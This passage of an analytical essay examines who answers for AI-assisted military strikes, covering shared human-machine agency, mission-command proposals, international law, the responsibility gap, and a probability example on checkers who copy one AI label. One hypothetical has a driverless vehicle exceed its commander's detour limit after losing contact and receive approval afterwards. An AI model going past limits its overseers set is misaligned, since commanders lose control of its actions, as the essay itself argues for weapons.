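Governments would have to agree internationally on each exception to the first two levels. This is much more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the line between levels 2 and 3 would be hard to enforce, because an officer who always picks the first of five suggestions is officially choosing at level 2 but in practice only approving at level 3. The scale also measures only how much a person does, not how well, and even the attack on the Kunduz hospital took place entirely at level 1.

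### When people and software decide together

Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks "control" is too narrow an idea. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) prefers "agency", the ability to make choices and act, and argues that people and machines share it when they work together. Either can have the larger share. An analyst who uses software to sort photographs by date keeps most of the agency, but keeps much less when shown a truck already labelled "hostile" and given ten seconds to object.

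Armed forces tend to describe AI as a tool that does what machines do best and leaves the rest to people. Bode replies that adding a machine changes how the people work and creates new weaknesses. For instance, people who only supervise find it hard to stay alert.

Bode says that machines have a share of agency, but she does not mean that anyone should blame them. She points out that the law needs human beings to hold responsible, and she worries that it will find the wrong ones. She borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb a crash, the person nearest to a failed machine may absorb the blame for a process they barely influenced.

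Air defence has the longest record of shared control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes operators who have almost nothing to do until they must judge, in a few seconds, whether an aircraft is hostile. She found that problems between people and complex machines contributed to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. She also argues that what armed forces do in practice sets the standard for human control. If they have accepted a few seconds of supervision since the 1970s, diplomats who promise "human control" may be promising only that.

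These cases are only a partial guide to air strikes, because a ship's crew can't delay its response to an incoming missile, while an officer considering a strike on a truck in a valley can often wait. But Bode's point about standards also applies to blame. Investigators judge an operator partly by what other trained operators would have done, so hurried approval becomes easier to excuse as armed forces get used to it.

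She recommends that armed forces map how people and machines work together in each task, then decide where they will accept giving the machine more control. She would accept this more readily for processing data than for nominating targets. The recommendation is sensible, but armed forces and their governments would still have to decide how much machine control is acceptable, which is the hard part.

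### Replacing control with command

Some researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control". *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from the problem that people cannot properly supervise machines that work much faster or slower than they do. Nobody can follow a cyber defence that reacts within milliseconds, or concentrate for weeks on an underwater drone crossing an empty ocean.

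Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would use it to set out what an autonomous system may do. They would write it with expert advice and without time pressure, after watching the system in simulations slowed down or sped up to a human pace. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what the commander had authorised.

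The medical comparison has an important flaw, because a patient who signs a directive accepts the consequences for their own body, while a commander signs one that affects other people who have not agreed to it. The directive could still show who made the decision and what they knew. It would work much like the limits a controller sets under Type 3 control, except that the commander would have more time to think about them. Devitt does not specify the legal requirements the directive would have to meet.

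Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, where the commander sets the purpose and the machine works out how to achieve it. They argue that close human control defeats the point of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. They also note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

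Their main example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander orders it to stay concealed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

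The example is a poor model for an air strike, even though the vehicle did what a good driver would have done. If a munition lost contact and attacked a launcher just outside its permitted area, approving the attack afterwards would not undo any mistaken deaths. Under US Air Force doctrine, even a human wing commander cannot use mission command to claim new authority. Before machines could have this kind of discretion over weapons, someone would have to decide which limits they may stretch and which they may never cross.

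### What the law asks of each person

International law has several ways of holding people and governments responsible for an unlawful strike:

| Rule | Who answers | What somebody must show |
|---|---|---|
| **Precautions in attack** | Those who plan or decide on the attack | They failed to take a feasible step to verify the target or reduce harm to civilians |
| **War crimes** | An individual | He or she committed a forbidden act with the required state of mind |
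| **Command responsibility** | A commander with effective control over people who committed a crime | The commander knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it |
| **State responsibility** | The government | Its forces broke international law, whether or not any individual committed a crime |

The duty to take precautions comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

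When control is shared, it is not obvious who counts as planning or deciding on a strike. Depending on how broadly those terms are read, they could cover an analyst who builds the file on a target or only the officer who approves it. Switzerland once entered a reservation limiting the duties of planners and deciders to officers commanding a battalion or more, but withdrew it in 2005.

Article 57 also requires forces to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain declared when it joined the treaty that this duty binds only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. On that view, the duty does not apply to an analyst who sees a mistake but cannot stop the attack.

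AI may raise the standard of what is feasible. If a program can compare an old record with a new satellite image in seconds, a commander will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check. AI may also influence the judgement that the law is supposed to test. *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), a legal thesis from Amsterdam, examines how machine learning shapes legal assessments in targeting. If a commander weighing civilian harm against military advantage got the estimate of harm from a program, for example, an inquiry would have to consider whether it was reasonable to rely on that program.

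A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, called the mental element. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. Someone who honestly mistakes a hospital for an enemy headquarters does not intend to attack a hospital, even if the mistake was careless. For the crime of attacking civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The difference matters for Minab because the UN mission based its finding of a war crime there on recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court.

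National law can punish lesser faults. Under American military law, for example, negligent dereliction of duty is a crime. The military imposed administrative penalties after Kunduz and brought no criminal charges, but this does not mean that none were available.

Under command responsibility, a commander is liable for failing to deal with a subordinate's crime. This rule is less useful if the analyst, the duty officer and the pilot all made honest mistakes, because there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. An autonomous weapon adds to the difficulty because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly over the decision to launch the weapon, if they could prove the mental element.

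State responsibility avoids most of these problems. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". A government cannot escape this responsibility by blaming software, because its own forces chose to use it. But the responsibility is hard to enforce, because an international court can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988.

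### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. This can happen in an air strike even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose an analyst reports that a truck is "probably" a missile launcher. A staff officer copies this into a form that has a box for the type of target but none for doubt, so the approving officer reads "launcher". The pilot receives an approved target and bombs what turns out to be a mobile crane. The analyst was honest, the staff officer filled in the form correctly, and the approving officer and the pilot relied on their colleagues. The doubt was lost because the form had no place for it, and whoever designed the form may have left the service years earlier.

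Autonomous weapons increase the number of people involved in a strike. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the commander, the people overseeing the weapon, the manufacturer, engineers, programmers and those who conducted the weapons review. Each could plead that they had a limited part in the decision and could not have predicted what the weapon would do.

One reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. If three people each had a duty to check the coordinates and none did, each is fully responsible for failing to check. Another is that the number of people involved is often an excuse for not looking closely at what each one did. The Kunduz investigators could say what each of the main participants had done wrong, and they found that the ground commander had wilfully broken the rules of engagement. Somebody approved the Minab strike, but the public does not know who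 because of secrecy.

These replies work when people neglected a duty, but not in the case of the analyst and the form, where everyone did the job as the organisation had defined it. The procedure was at fault there, so the people who should answer for it are those who had the power to change it and knew, or should have known, that it dropped expressions of doubt.

The "responsibility gap" is a stronger claim than the problem of many hands, where many people may each be slightly at fault, because in a true gap no human would be at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Just Security distinguishes this gap from the danger that people will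 off-load moral responsibility for killing onto the weapon.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions, and so a chain of responsibility, always leads to the use of an autonomous system. They are right that people bought, approved and launched the weapon, but causing a death is not the same as being to blame for it. Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include knowledge and the ability to foresee the consequences, and a person in the chain may have lacked both. Hepworth and colleagues also want the military unit to be accountable. That could work for retraining or for withdrawing a weapon, but not for imprisonment.

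A better reply to the gap is that unpredictability can itself be a reason for blame. A commander who knows that a munition sometimes attacks tractors, and releases it over farmland at harvest time, knowingly takes the risk. The same goes for an official who approves a weapon after tests that were obviously too easy. Under this view, a gap would remain only when everybody took reasonable care and the failure was still a surprise. Such accidents also happen with ordinary bombs, for instance when a guidance fin jams.

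Even so, the remaining cases could matter more with autonomous weapons, because every copy of a weapon can have the same hidden fault. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts" when such weapons commit serious violations, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Survivors could then claim compensation from the state, and governments would have a financial reason to test their weapons properly. This would not satisfy people who think someone must be found guilty for a death in war, but it would be worse to blame someone who is not guilty.

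### Three checkers and one source

The number of people who approve a target matters less than whether they can make different mistakes. As an illustration, suppose that three people check each proposed target and that each of them misses a wrong target one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

Now suppose that all three checkers rely only on the same AI identification, which fails to flag a wrong target one time in ten. When the software makes that mistake, all three repeat it, so the chance that they approve a wrong target is one in ten, the same as with a single checker.

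Most headquarters would fall somewhere in between. If the checkers simply copy the software in some cases and work independently in the rest, then out of 1,000 wrong targets:

| How often all three copy the software | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| **Never** | 1 |
| **One case in ten** | About 11 |
| **Half of cases** | About 50 |
| **Always** | 100 |

The second row is the most worrying. Three people who think for themselves 90% of the time let through about 11 times as many wrong targets as three who always do, yet a manager watching them work might notice little wrong.

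Adding a fourth person who reads the same screen would not help if everyone copies the software's answer. A fourth person who examined separate evidence, and also missed one wrong target in ten, would cut the failures from 100 to 10. Even an independent check that missed half of the wrong targets would cut the failures to 50.

The figure of one in a thousand is optimistic for any real headquarters, with or without AI. Checkers share bad weather, training and a wish to help soldiers in danger, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Software can make shared mistakes more likely by showing everyone the same confident label. It can also make them less likely, for example if a second program, built by different people and using radar instead of video, is designed to find reasons to reject the target.

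Independent checks also lead to more genuine targets being rejected. If each of the three people wrongly rejects one genuine target in twenty, and any one of them can stop an attack, together they will reject about one in seven. Commanders may reasonably accept that loss when the target is a warehouse, but they will be more reluctant when it is a mortar firing on their own troops.

### Making it possible to answer

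The simplest remedy is to record the name of the person who approves each strike. That person then has to explain the decision, and may take more care because of it. But recording a name does little good if the person had no time to think. An officer who personally approved all of the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran would have had about four minutes for each, even without sleeping. That officer would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions over which they had little real control. Armed forces could limit how many strikes one person may approve in a shift, and let that person refuse a strike without having to prove that the target is civilian.

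They should also name the person responsible for each check that comes before approval, including comparing the target's coordinates with the no-strike list and confirming the age of the intelligence. This rule would have covered the omissions at both Kunduz and Minab, and it takes very little effort.

Good records would make it easier to tell a careless officer from one whom the system misled. For each strike, the log could keep the images and warnings each person saw, the software version, and the options the software ranked and those it left out. It should also keep expressions of doubt, such as "probably", so that the approving officer sees them. The recordings from the gunship at Kunduz show how much investigators can learn from what people said at the time. However, a log can show that a photograph was open for nine seconds but not that anyone looked at it properly. People who know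 that a log will protect them may also concentrate on meeting its formal requirements.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the software to give reasons that its users can understand. They concede that many of the best-performing learning systems cannot yet do this. Reasons would help an officer who has the evidence to test them, but a plausible explanation of a wrong identification could make an officer without that evidence more likely to accept the mistake.

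Giving the people with the best view of the target the power to stop an attack would address a failure that recurs throughout these cases. These people are often junior, far away, or not on the right radio channel. An analyst's objection to a planned strike could automatically hold it until the approving officer replies in writing. In a firefight an automatic hold might get soldiers killed, so the objection could instead go straight to the pilot and the ground commander, who would have to acknowledge it before the next attack. On Britain's reading of Article 57, giving analysts real power to stop an attack would also give them a legal duty to use it, which some may not welcome.

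Judging by the calculation, it seems better to spend money on separate evidence before adding more approvals. One cheap method is to have a checker record an opinion before seeing the software's label. Another is to assign a small team to argue that the target is civilian, as the Pentagon's red teams did before the cuts. These checks suit planned strikes and slower dynamic ones. When troops are under fire, there may be time for only one independent check, and the best source for it will often be the pilot's sensors.

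None of this will hold anyone accountable if the organisation that carried out the strike also controls the inquiry. An outside investigator would need access to secret records, the power to question witnesses, and independence from the chain of command under examination. The UN mission on Minab was independent but did not have the records, while the Pentagon's investigators presumably had them but lacked independence. A national inspector with security clearance who reports to the legislature could have both. Governments object that publication would reveal how they find targets, which is sometimes true, but an inspector can withhold those details and still publish what went wrong and who was responsible.

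The inquiry should also start automatically, for example when credible reports of civilian deaths pass a set number, and a public summary should be due on a fixed date. Ministers could not then decline to investigate or hold back the findings until after an election.
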